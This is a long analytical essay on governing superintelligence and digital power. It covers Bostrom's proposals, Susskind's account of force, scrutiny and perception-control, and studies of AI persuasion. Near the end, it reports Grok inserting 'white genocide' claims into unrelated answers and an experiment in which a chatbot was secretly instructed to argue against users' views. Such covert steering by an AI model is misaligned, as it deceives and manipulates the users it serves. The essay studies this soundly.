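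Katzke and Futerman describe almost the same attack, but as a way for a race to end in war. The two accounts differ on whether the threat would work without being carried out. Nuclear deterrence has an advantage because a missile launch is easy to recognise and retaliation comes afterwards, whereas a state that wants to stop a superintelligence has to act before it exists. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks a sufficiently strong AI could presumably overturn nuclear deterrence, so a state that waited for proof might then be unable to respond.

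Governments would therefore have to agree on a point at which progress became intolerable and detect when a rival had reached it, both of which are hard if AI improves gradually. METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic, yet their estimate of progress ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less. Its government might start a war over an ordinary product if the agency overestimated a rival's progress, or make its threat too late if the agency underestimated it. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay, because destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere or the knowledge of the people who made it.

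Still, deterrence could prevent a singleton if the leading states remained close in capability and vulnerable to one another. Each would then have a reason to limit its most dangerous projects and let rivals inspect them. Deterrence offers much less protection against a group that seizes power inside its own country. China might sabotage an American project that threatened China, but it would have no reason to risk war to defend constitutional government in the United States.

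## Bostrom's proposals for governing the arrival of superintelligence

Bostrom thought a single power might come to rule the world, but he was slower to say what governments should do about it. His advice came mainly in three papers and changed a good deal between them. The first set out standards for judging any policy on superintelligence. In 2019 he argued that civilisation might survive some inventions only with worldwide surveillance and a strong global authority. By 2025 he recommended that companies build advanced AI and sell shares to anyone who wanted them.

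### Advice for people who disagree

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, looked for advice that people with very different politics could accept. Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn worked with Bostrom at Oxford, and the three revised the paper several times between 2016 and its publication in a book in 2020. They assumed that cheap machines would be able to do almost all human work within this century and asked what policies should follow, but they did not argue that superintelligence was coming.

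Bostrom and colleagues look for a simple rule that starts with the emphasis someone thinks governments should give to a goal today, such as economic equality, and gives the emphasis the same person should favor in the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. A socialist and a libertarian start with different emphases, but both may have reason to move in the same direction. The paper calls this a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point.

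The result depends on the choice of function. If *f*(*X*) = *X* + 2, everyone moves by the same amount, including people who now give equality no weight. If *f*(*X*) = 3*X*, those people stay where they are while the socialist moves a long way, and the gap between them widens. The method allows either function, and choosing between them requires an argument about what each side values and why. Bostrom and colleagues admit that if every ideology reacted in its own way, *f* would be only a "lookup table".

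Bostrom and his co-authors group their conclusions under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Their most original point about allocation is that a large enough economy could be generous to everyone with a small share of its output. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost $304 trillion, which would be 5 percent of world output if output reached about $6 quadrillion. That is roughly six doublings from the 2017 level. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two hundred years. Hanson thinks that output could double every year, or even every month, once machines match people.

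In a world that rich, the choice between giving away 0.1 percent and 10 percent of the richest state's income might hardly matter, but the difference between 0.1 percent and nothing would be enormous. Bostrom and colleagues therefore care more about making sure generosity never falls to zero than about raising its average level. They also think fairness requires a share for everyone exposed to the risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI.

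On population, they consider what would happen to elections if digital minds could vote. A digital mind could copy itself, and the copies might all vote alike. If one digital citizen and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber 200 million human voters after 28 days. A democracy would have to deny votes to minds that were just like people, restrict the creation of new ones, or let anyone who could afford enough copies buy an election. In a footnote, they suggest that a mind could split its vote with each copy, so that copying would not increase the group's influence.

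Bostrom and colleagues use consent as their example under process. People may agree to many things that nobody is allowed to force on them, but this principle depends on their being able to refuse. A "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anybody into almost anything, would undermine it. They suggest that a person's consent might count only if they had a capable AI adviser.

Some of the paper's advice is less neutral than its method is supposed to be. The paper recommends limiting "permutation", by which it means a reshuffling that makes future wealth depend less on present wealth. Limiting permutation favours people who are already rich. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that if everyone were randomly assigned a new place in society, the poor would gain on average at the expense of the elite, but adds that people who favour redistribution usually want less inequality rather than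 for a few people to trade places by luck.

The most far-reaching suggestion comes under the efficiency heading. Developers in a race may skip safety tests, or somebody may discover a cheap weapon that could destroy humanity. Preventing disaster in either case might take drastic measures, and Bostrom and colleagues want those measures to be available before anyone needs them. One way would be to favour forms of development that "empower some actor with a decisive strategic advantage", which that actor could use to stabilise the world if necessary.

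But as with a bad singleton, nobody could overrule such an actor. The suggestion also conflicts with the paper's own goal of limiting concentrations of power. If governments accepted it, each would want to be that actor, which would give them another reason to race.

### A black ball in the urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) explains why the world might need stabilising. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

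Bostrom's main illustration starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atom bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of metal, some glass and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Governments could have banned glass, but fragments would have remained everywhere. Before long, any inventive science student could have worked out the method, and somebody would have used it.

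The hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
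- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. The paper calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

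| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that its users underestimate | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution before first use |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
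| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause great harm | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |

Experts sometimes miss a hidden risk. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. A race to superintelligence can belong to type 2a, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless.

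### The case for watching everybody

For type-1 vulnerabilities, the obvious alternative to surveillance is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy things, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual." He estimates that halving this group would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how large it must be for a given black ball to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, a range of three powers of ten, and the residual is now 1,000 people. Halving it helps only if the required number lies between 500 and 1,000. That interval covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a power of ten, which is a tenth of the range, or a twentieth if the range covers six powers of ten.

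He therefore turns to policing, and describes a system with a deliberately Orwellian name, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police.

Bostrom calculates that a surveillance system would cost less than 1 percent of world output if its price fell to about $140 per person a year. That price is hypothetical, not an estimate of the current cost. Watching 7.6 billion people would then cost $1.06 trillion a year, which is 1.3 percent of 2017 world output at market exchange rates ($81 trillion) and 0.8 percent after adjusting for purchasing power ($128 trillion). Errors matter more than the price. If one person in a million is a would-be destroyer, the world has about 8,000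 of them. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every would-be destroyer if it also caught them all. Bostrom thinks the public would accept imprisoning people at that ratio after the loss of a few great cities.

Policing inside each country would not be enough, because a plotter in a single state that refused to monitor its citizens could kill billions of people elsewhere. It also would not stop states from attacking one another. Bostrom therefore wants an authority able to make states cooperate on the most serious matters. Under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower that could impose order in an emergency would be enough, so this proposal keeps the earlier paper's idea of empowering a single actor.

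He also doubts that governments could wait for the danger to appear. Treaties take years or decades, as the slow progress of nuclear disarmament shows, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. One compromise would be to build the surveillance system in advance but leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be dangerous even if nobody meant to use it. He suggests reducing the danger by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and having the system reveal only the information needed.

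### Objections to the panopticon

Bostrom presents the panopticon as one consideration among several and gives no verdict on whether the world should build it, though critics have often treated it as a plan. Futurism quotes him telling a TED audience that mass surveillance and global governance had "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". But his article appeared in a policy journal, and its opening summary says civilisation "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general defence against one kind of black ball, so a hurried official could easily miss the qualifications. *Democratising Risk* calls this problem "response risk", the risk that the study of existential risk will recommend cures that do more harm than good. The paper warns that this risk is high and calls for more democratic judgment of such recommendations.

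The missing half of the calculation is easy to write down. Let *p* be the chance of a black ball that would otherwise devastate civilisation, *s* the chance that surveillance would stop it, *t* the chance that the system would itself bring about a lasting tyranny, and *b* the badness of that tyranny compared with devastation. The system is worth having, on these grounds alone, only if

*p* × *s* > *t* × *b*

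If the chance of a black ball is 10 percent and the system works half the time, it lowers the chance of devastation by 5 percentage points. If tyranny would be as bad as devastation, a system with a 6 percent chance of causing it would be expected to do more harm than good. Bostrom says a lot about the chance of a black ball but, as he acknowledges, almost nothing about how much the system might raise the chance of tyranny. He does point out that it could lower that chance, since a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

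*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, accepts that Bostrom's argument is only partial but still rejects it. It argues that surveillance is unnecessary against an engineered plague if vaccines and protective equipment can do the job, and insufficient because a state that watches everybody may release a plague itself. The point about vaccines is good, and Bostrom also wants to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but he doubts that this is enough where attack remains easier than defence. There is no equivalent of a vaccine against a nuclear explosion, so the objection works for only some black balls.

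In a footnote, Bostrom considers a danger much like the one Drexler described: AI police and robot workers could let rulers kill much of their own population. He replies that such rulers would have less reason to kill anyone, since the police would keep them safe and a small part of the new wealth would support everybody. This reply addresses two motives for mass murder but leaves out hatred and ideology, which have mattered at least as much.

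Another danger, according to the astronomer Milan Ćirković in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is that creeping totalitarianism could radicalise more people and so enlarge the group that surveillance is supposed to contain. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how common it is. And by the logarithmic argument above, doubling the number of would-be destroyers would raise the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, so the effect would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of surveillance that worked.

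Ćirković offers his ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies. He also defends Bostrom against the charge, which he finds in *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), of promoting totalitarianism regardless of the threat. His main proposal is to look into the urn. Researchers would map possible technologies and their connections, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that governments could steer away from the dangerous branches. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without replacing every part because she knows how the parts fit together.

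A good map of dangerous technologies would be better than universal surveillance, but it would also show anyone who wanted to cause mass destruction where to look. Bostrom had already warned that risk assessment can spread dangerous knowledge. Mapping is most useful when a dangerous technology requires rare materials or large laboratories, because governments can control those even after the knowledge has spread.

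### Shares in the company that builds AGI

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes governing AGI development through stock markets and company law instead of a new world authority. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, people and governments around the world could buy shares, and the host government would promise not to seize the business. Bostrom considers this roughly what already happens, though the leading companies could be much more open to investors. He intends the model for the period before full superintelligence.

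In his most detailed version, a single American "AGI Corp" sells shares to anyone, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. It could place data centres abroad so that the US government could not seize everything. Foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would shut down unless enough of those governments kept sending approval. Investors in many countries, including powerful ones, would then have a reason to defend the company's independence, and a rival such as China could buy into the project instead of trying to beat or sabotage it.

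Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, and supports the claim with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. Rank the world's people from poorest to richest and plot the share of the total held by everyone up to each point. If *B* is the area under that curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2*B*. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's people. If they control a national project equally and nobody else has any say, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area is a triangle with base 0.042 and height 1, so *B* = 0.021 and the coefficient is

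1 − 0.042 = 0.958, or about 0.96

Bostrom's own estimate of the coefficient for world share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. He adjusts it upwards from 0.889, the coefficient for all wealth, because shares are more concentrated than other assets. By the same formula, the world would have a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 if 8 to 10 percent of people owned everything equally and the rest owned nothing. So open investment looks about twice as inclusive as an American project.

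The comparison omits several things, most importantly control. Bostrom allows for different classes of share, for example some with one vote and others with 1,000. If founders held 1 percent of the shares, each carrying 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes (1,000 of every 1,099). Investors around the world would share the profits but have almost no say in decisions. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be widely spread too, but the figure of 0.90 to 0.92 doesn't depend on whether they are.

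That figure also describes share ownership in general, whereas a particular AI company may belong mostly to its founders and early backers, at least until they sell. The company would still operate under American law, so American voters would have influence over it that foreigners lacked. The calculation includes this political control only for the national project. Bostrom notes, however, that many countries would tax their residents' dividends and spend the money on people who own no shares, which would spread the benefits further.

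An American project is also an easy alternative for open investment to beat. The United States and the European Union together have almost 10 percent of the world's people. If they ran a project jointly and all their citizens had an equal say, the coefficient would be about 0.90, as good as the best figure for open investment, and adding Japan or Brazil would improve it. Bostrom accepts that international projects could be more inclusive, but he objects that they would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies, and that governments and companies with power now would probably not agree to them. Much of his case for open investment therefore depends on practicality, and the fairness argument is weaker than it looks from the numbers.

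### Critics of open investment

Some critics object that open investment would reward the wrong people by protecting the fortunes of founders and early investors, who may have made a catastrophe more likely by starting a race. One critic had turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic for that reason. Bostrom answered that the economy rarely ties rewards to effects on human survival, and that governments should be reluctant to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules. He said governments could still tax very large gains more heavily, such as by adding 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the rate stayed well below 100 percent.

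Others doubt that any American promise would hold, particularly under Donald Trump. Bostrom replied that foreigners still buy American government bonds at fairly ordinary interest rates, so they must trust the country's basic financial commitments. But defaulting on bonds would damage the government's credit for a modest gain, whereas seizing the first AGI might give it a decisive military lead. The temptation would be greatest when the company was most valuable, and trust in bonds is weak evidence that the promise would hold then.

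Critics also complain that the model does nothing about an AI that escapes control or a company that uses its AI to take power. Bostrom said that every rival model has the same gap, and that his at least lets both the company and the government block a dangerous system. In a national project, only the government can. The second veto is useful if the people who hold the two vetoes are independent, but adds little if a president and a chief executive want the same thing. Bostrom acknowledged that the model also does not suit anyone who thinks AGI development should stop altogether.

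The new proposal keeps parts of the old ones. In the version with a single company, the American government might hold back the company's competitors, which would again produce one very powerful actor. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. He also returns to the idea of generosity, calculating that if one person ended up owning 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. The arithmetic works, since 0.1 percent would be one galaxy, and 100 billion stars divided among 8 billion people is about twelve each. He warns, however, that people may find this prospect too unreal to stop them fighting over their share now.

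In an early 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered when to build superintelligence. He compared the decision to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone now alive will eventually die. For example, if people could expect another 40 years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, building it would raise average life expectancy unless the chance that it would kill everyone exceeded 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. This calculation counts only people who already exist, and it does not settle whether anyone may take such a gamble on behalf of people who would refuse it. In many of the cases he models, Bostrom favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

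### What governments and companies did in November 2026

The international steps taken so far fall well short of what the 2019 paper called for. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two states most likely to find themselves in a race, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Unlike the EU's AI Act and some American state laws, the declaration is not binding. It is closer to the loose international framework that Bostrom hoped might develop around privately owned companies.

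Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A year is very fast for a treaty, but at the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks that AI can complete will grow about tenfold in that time. Bostrom similarly complained that the UN's 2024 proposals, which included a scientific panel and help for poorer countries, might take years or decades to develop into an agency able to govern AGI.

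A company can act faster. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Its smaller-scale research continues.

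Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is roughly what Bostrom's work predicts. He wrote in 2019 that one actor's caution may do little when several powerful actors have reasons to press ahead, and in 2025 that a leader has less room to pause when others are close behind. The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could still make Anthropic's own model safer, even if the rest of the industry barely slows down.

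## Susskind's account of how digital systems exercise power

Jamie Susskind wrote *Future Politics* (2018) about technology that people already used or might soon use, such as self-driving cars, search engines and software that sorts job applications, whereas Bostrom's proposals are mostly about machines that nobody has built yet. Susskind said in the Centre for Public Impact's *A conversation with Jamie Susskind on the tech revolution* (2018) that he was trying to look about ten years ahead. His central argument is that whoever controls such technology has political power, even if they have no role in government.

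Susskind's argument starts from his view that digital systems were becoming more capable, more widespread and better supplied with data. He called the world that these changes would produce the "digital lifeworld". His favourite example of the systems' growing ability was Go, a board game that people had long considered too complex for a computer. In a 2019 talk at the NEXT conference, he recalled that a program beat the best human players and that its successor then beat that program 100 games to none.

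Susskind expected the world to hold at least 40 zettabytes of data by 2020, the equivalent of more than 3 million books for every living person, according to a review in E-International Relations. The research firm IDC later estimated that the world created or copied 64 zettabytes that year, but that less than 2 percent of it survived into 2021. The volume of data is also a poor measure of how much anyone knows about a person, since an hour of film takes up more space than a lifetime of bank statements.

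Brian Clegg, who reviewed *Future Politics* for a popular science blog, thought it greatly underestimated how long people take to adopt new things. He pointed out that builders can make houses with no net carbon emissions, but hardly anyone lives in one. He expected self-driving cars to spread slowly too, partly because the families of people they killed would blame the technology, however many other lives it saved. So far he has been right about the cars. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but people still drive almost every car on the road.

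### Force

Susskind used "force" to mean the power of a technology to determine what its users can and cannot do. The idea comes from the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates behaviour much as laws, prices and social norms do. Drivers can break a speeding law and risk a fine, but they cannot speed if the car's software prevents it. Jamie Bartlett, who reviewed Susskind's book for the Catholic Herald, picked out another of its examples, a digital currency that taxes self-employed people the moment a customer pays them.

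Lessig was writing mainly about the internet. Susskind applied the idea to physical objects and paid more attention to who would write the rules. Open Letters Review's *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind* quotes his concern about "private entities able to use force against us" and about systems that act without human oversight.

At the NEXT conference, Susskind compared a door with a "do not enter" sign to a locked door. Most people occasionally take too much at a buffet or dodge a fare, and he thought a free society needs some of this slack. It matters most in an emergency. A police officer can excuse a driver who is rushing somebody to hospital, but a car can make an exception only if its programmers anticipated the case or its software can evaluate excuses. In the second case, the driver would have to plead with a car company's machine.

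Bartlett added that people who can never do anything bad can never choose to do anything good. That overstates the effect of a speed limiter, since a driver who cannot speed can still decide whether to let another car in. The worry would be more serious if software enforced most rules.

Some of Susskind's own examples show that such rules don't always hold. In 2009 Barack Obama gave the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, a set of classic films on DVD, and Brown could not play them because the discs carried a code for North America. But many shops sold players that ignored the code. Susskind told Borek in *The Age of Technology Requires Us All to Reimagine Politics* that a tweet of more than 280 characters won't send. Since 2023 Twitter, now called X, has let paying subscribers write up to 25,000 characters.

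### Speed limits in European cars

The European Union now requires something close to the car Susskind describes. Under a regulation adopted in 2019, every new model since July 2022 and every new car sold since July 2024 must have intelligent speed assistance. The system works out the local speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map, or both. If the car exceeds the limit, the system must warn the driver with a sound or a vibration, make the accelerator push back against the driver's foot, or reduce the engine's power, depending on which method the manufacturer chose.

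Whichever method the EU's speed-assistance system uses, the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator normally. The driver can also switch it off, although it comes back on the next time the car starts. It doesn't report anyone to the police. In Susskind's terms, the system discourages speeding but doesn't force drivers to comply.

The forecast failed here because legislators decided, for good practical reasons, against using the technology in that way, even though it was ready. Cameras misread signs, and a car that suddenly slowed on a motorway because its camera had read the limit for a side road could cause a crash. The EU also wanted drivers to remain responsible for their speed.

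Stricter limits apply where somebody other than the driver controls the vehicle. An employer, a court or an owner can impose a limit that millions of voting motorists would probably refuse. Since the 1990s, European rules have required heavy lorries to have devices that hold them to 90 kilometres an hour, and drivers cannot override them. In Virginia, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets judges order speed limiters for people convicted of driving at extreme speeds. When Paris wanted rental scooters to go no faster than 10 kilometres an hour in hundreds of busy areas, the rental companies changed the software.

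Software can also break the law. A self-driving car enforces its maker's version of the traffic laws, including any mistakes. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn, but they could not write a ticket because there was no driver. A few months later, Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

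### Scrutiny

Susskind gave two reasons why gathering data about people is a form of power. First, people who know they are being watched discipline themselves, an idea that comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975) discusses a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century, where prisoners can never tell whether the guard in the central tower is looking at them, so they behave as if he always is. Second, records help governments and companies predict what people will do and influence them with what Susskind called "tailor-made carrots and sticks". Susskind's main addition to Foucault was the permanent record, since a database can keep for decades most of what Bentham's guard would forget.

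Cameras change behaviour, though less than Bentham hoped surveillance would. A 2019 review of forty years of research found that crime fell by about 13 percent in places with closed-circuit television compared with similar places without it. The review found the clearest effect in car parks and no significant effect on violent crime.

Political behaviour is harder to measure, but the United States provided a case in 2025. In March, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas, and would cancel visas. Three unions sued in October, including the United Auto Workers, which represents many graduate students. More than 60 percent of its surveyed members who knew about the monitoring said they had changed what they did on social media, as did over 80 percent of the non-citizens among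 them. The unions collected these answers for a lawsuit, so the answers may overstate the effect. Susskind's account would still predict the difference between citizens and non-citizens, since non-citizens had more to lose. The difference also suggests that people fear punishment more than being watched.

Police and employers in democracies have expanded their monitoring too:

- London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests, or one for roughly every 3,200 faces. It counted ten false alerts. In January 2026 the British government announced that it would increase the number of police vans with this equipment from ten to fifty.
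- An OECD survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms, published in 2025, found that 90 percent of American firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate their staff. The average was 79 percent in four European countries, and 40 percent of Japanese firms did so. Much of this software is older and simpler than today's AI.

Evidence that records make people predictable is much weaker. In a study published in 2020, 160 research teams tried to predict how children from 4,242 American families would be doing at fifteen, using almost 13,000 pieces of information collected since birth. The best models explained about 20 percent of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes, which included eviction. They predicted barely better than a simple formula with four variables. Newer AI might improve on this, but its data would still not include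 events that hadn't happened yet.

Susskind's example of tailored influence was Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data to target individual American voters with political messages. Argyle et al. (2025) tested such tailoring with AI and found no evidence that tailored messages persuade much better than a single generic one. Punishing people requires far less data. An employer who learns that someone is organising a union can dismiss that person without predicting anything, and police can likewise arrest a protester. The Chinese evidence on facial recognition and unrest also concerns this cruder use of data.

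### Perception-control

Most people cannot see for themselves what is happening in parliament or in another country, so they depend on whoever chooses the news, ranks the search results and orders the social media feed. Susskind called the power to make these choices perception-control, and argued that it determines what people care about and discuss, and eventually what they want. Open Letters Review found his description "somewhat vague". The criticism has some merit, because the description covers everything from a search ranking to outright lies.

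The political theorist Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974, expanded in 2005), described three ways to have power over people. A government that wants to build a dam can defeat the villagers who oppose it in a vote, keep the dam off the agenda, or bring the villagers to want the dam, so that no one thinks of objecting. Lukes held that power is "at its most effective when least observable", which suggests that the third way is the strongest. Susskind made a narrower claim when he told the Carnegie Council that the most powerful way to stop something from changing is to keep it off the agenda. He added personalisation to Lukes's account. Everybody who bought a newspaper saw the same front page and could notice what it left out, but if each person's feed is different, nobody knows what the others are missing.

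Control of the agenda has measurable effects. In an experiment published in 2017, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to run stories on a particular subject in a week chosen at random. Social media posts about the subject increased over that week by a total of about 63 percent of a normal day's volume.

Experiments with feeds have had mixed results. During the 2020 American election campaign, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. This changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. A study of about 5,000 American users of X, published in *Nature* in 2026, also found that switching the algorithm off had little effect. But switching it on for seven weeks moved users' opinions to the right, including their views on which issues mattered most. Users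 had started to follow accounts that the algorithm showed them, and they kept following these accounts after it was switched off. If that happens on other platforms, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off will not measure the influence the algorithm has already had.

### AI against expert persuaders

Chatbots give their owners another way to affect what people believe, because a chatbot can argue with each user individually. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test how well AI persuades. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which it was, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.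 A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

AI outperformed every group of human persuaders. One group included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the subjects, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another was made up of professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations each.

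| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. Their row compares them only with the AI in the same experiment.

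The AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it could write more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

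In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of this had worn off when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on donations.

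*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a separate comparison with 19,145 participants, found that leading AI models also persuade people better than standard campaign advertisements do.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and been paid for it. A company that wanted to influence the public secretly would instead have to do so in its answers to whatever users asked. A clumsy example came in May 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball.

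Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a subtler version in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot resembling commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups for another eight weeks. One group got a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but at the end each person had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

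Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the open conversation moved it by 0.49. The researchers also estimated how people would have voted on a payment of $1,500 a month. The open conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points, and the hidden argument changed it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

The result was weak partly because the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the subject, so the researchers put an economics story and some suggested questions on everyone's home screen. Even then, 40 percent of the group never encountered it. But this explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that the hidden argument moved the people it reached by about 0.09 points, less than a fifth of the effect of the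 open conversation. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a hidden attempt and 212 in an open one.

The influence wasn't completely hidden. Users of the secretly instructed chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it, although they didn't use it less during the experiment.

These results count strongly against the idea that an argument works better when people don't notice it. They count less against the idea that a company could gain more from covert influence, because it can reach all its users that way, while open persuasion reaches only those who agree to a debate. On these figures, a company would need open conversations with about one user in ten to move average opinion as much as eight weeks of hidden argument:

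0.05 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.10

Few people seem to want such conversations. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Open persuasion also has less of an advantage if its effect fades. If the 0.49 points shrank as much as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, about 0.07 points would remain after some months. The hidden effect might fade too, but Velez and colleagues measured it at the end of eight weeks, whereas they measured the open effect immediately.

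The experiment also tested only covert argument. Susskind's remark about the agenda concerns omission, and this experiment could not have detected the influence of a chatbot that never mentioned basic income. Lukes meant an even slower process, the shaping of people's wants over many years. The experiment on X's algorithm is closer to what Susskind described, and it did find an effect.

### Companies, states and wealth

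Susskind forecast that power would concentrate in the state and the large technology companies, because they would control the technology behind all three forms. He told the Centre for Public Impact that companies would hold most of this power at first and that governments would then take it over for their own purposes. He didn't think technology made this inevitable. He said the economic system around the internet had concentrated power, although people had expected its network structure to spread it. He also told Borek that markets could not reliably regulate these companies, because a service that everybody's friends already use tends to become a monopoly.

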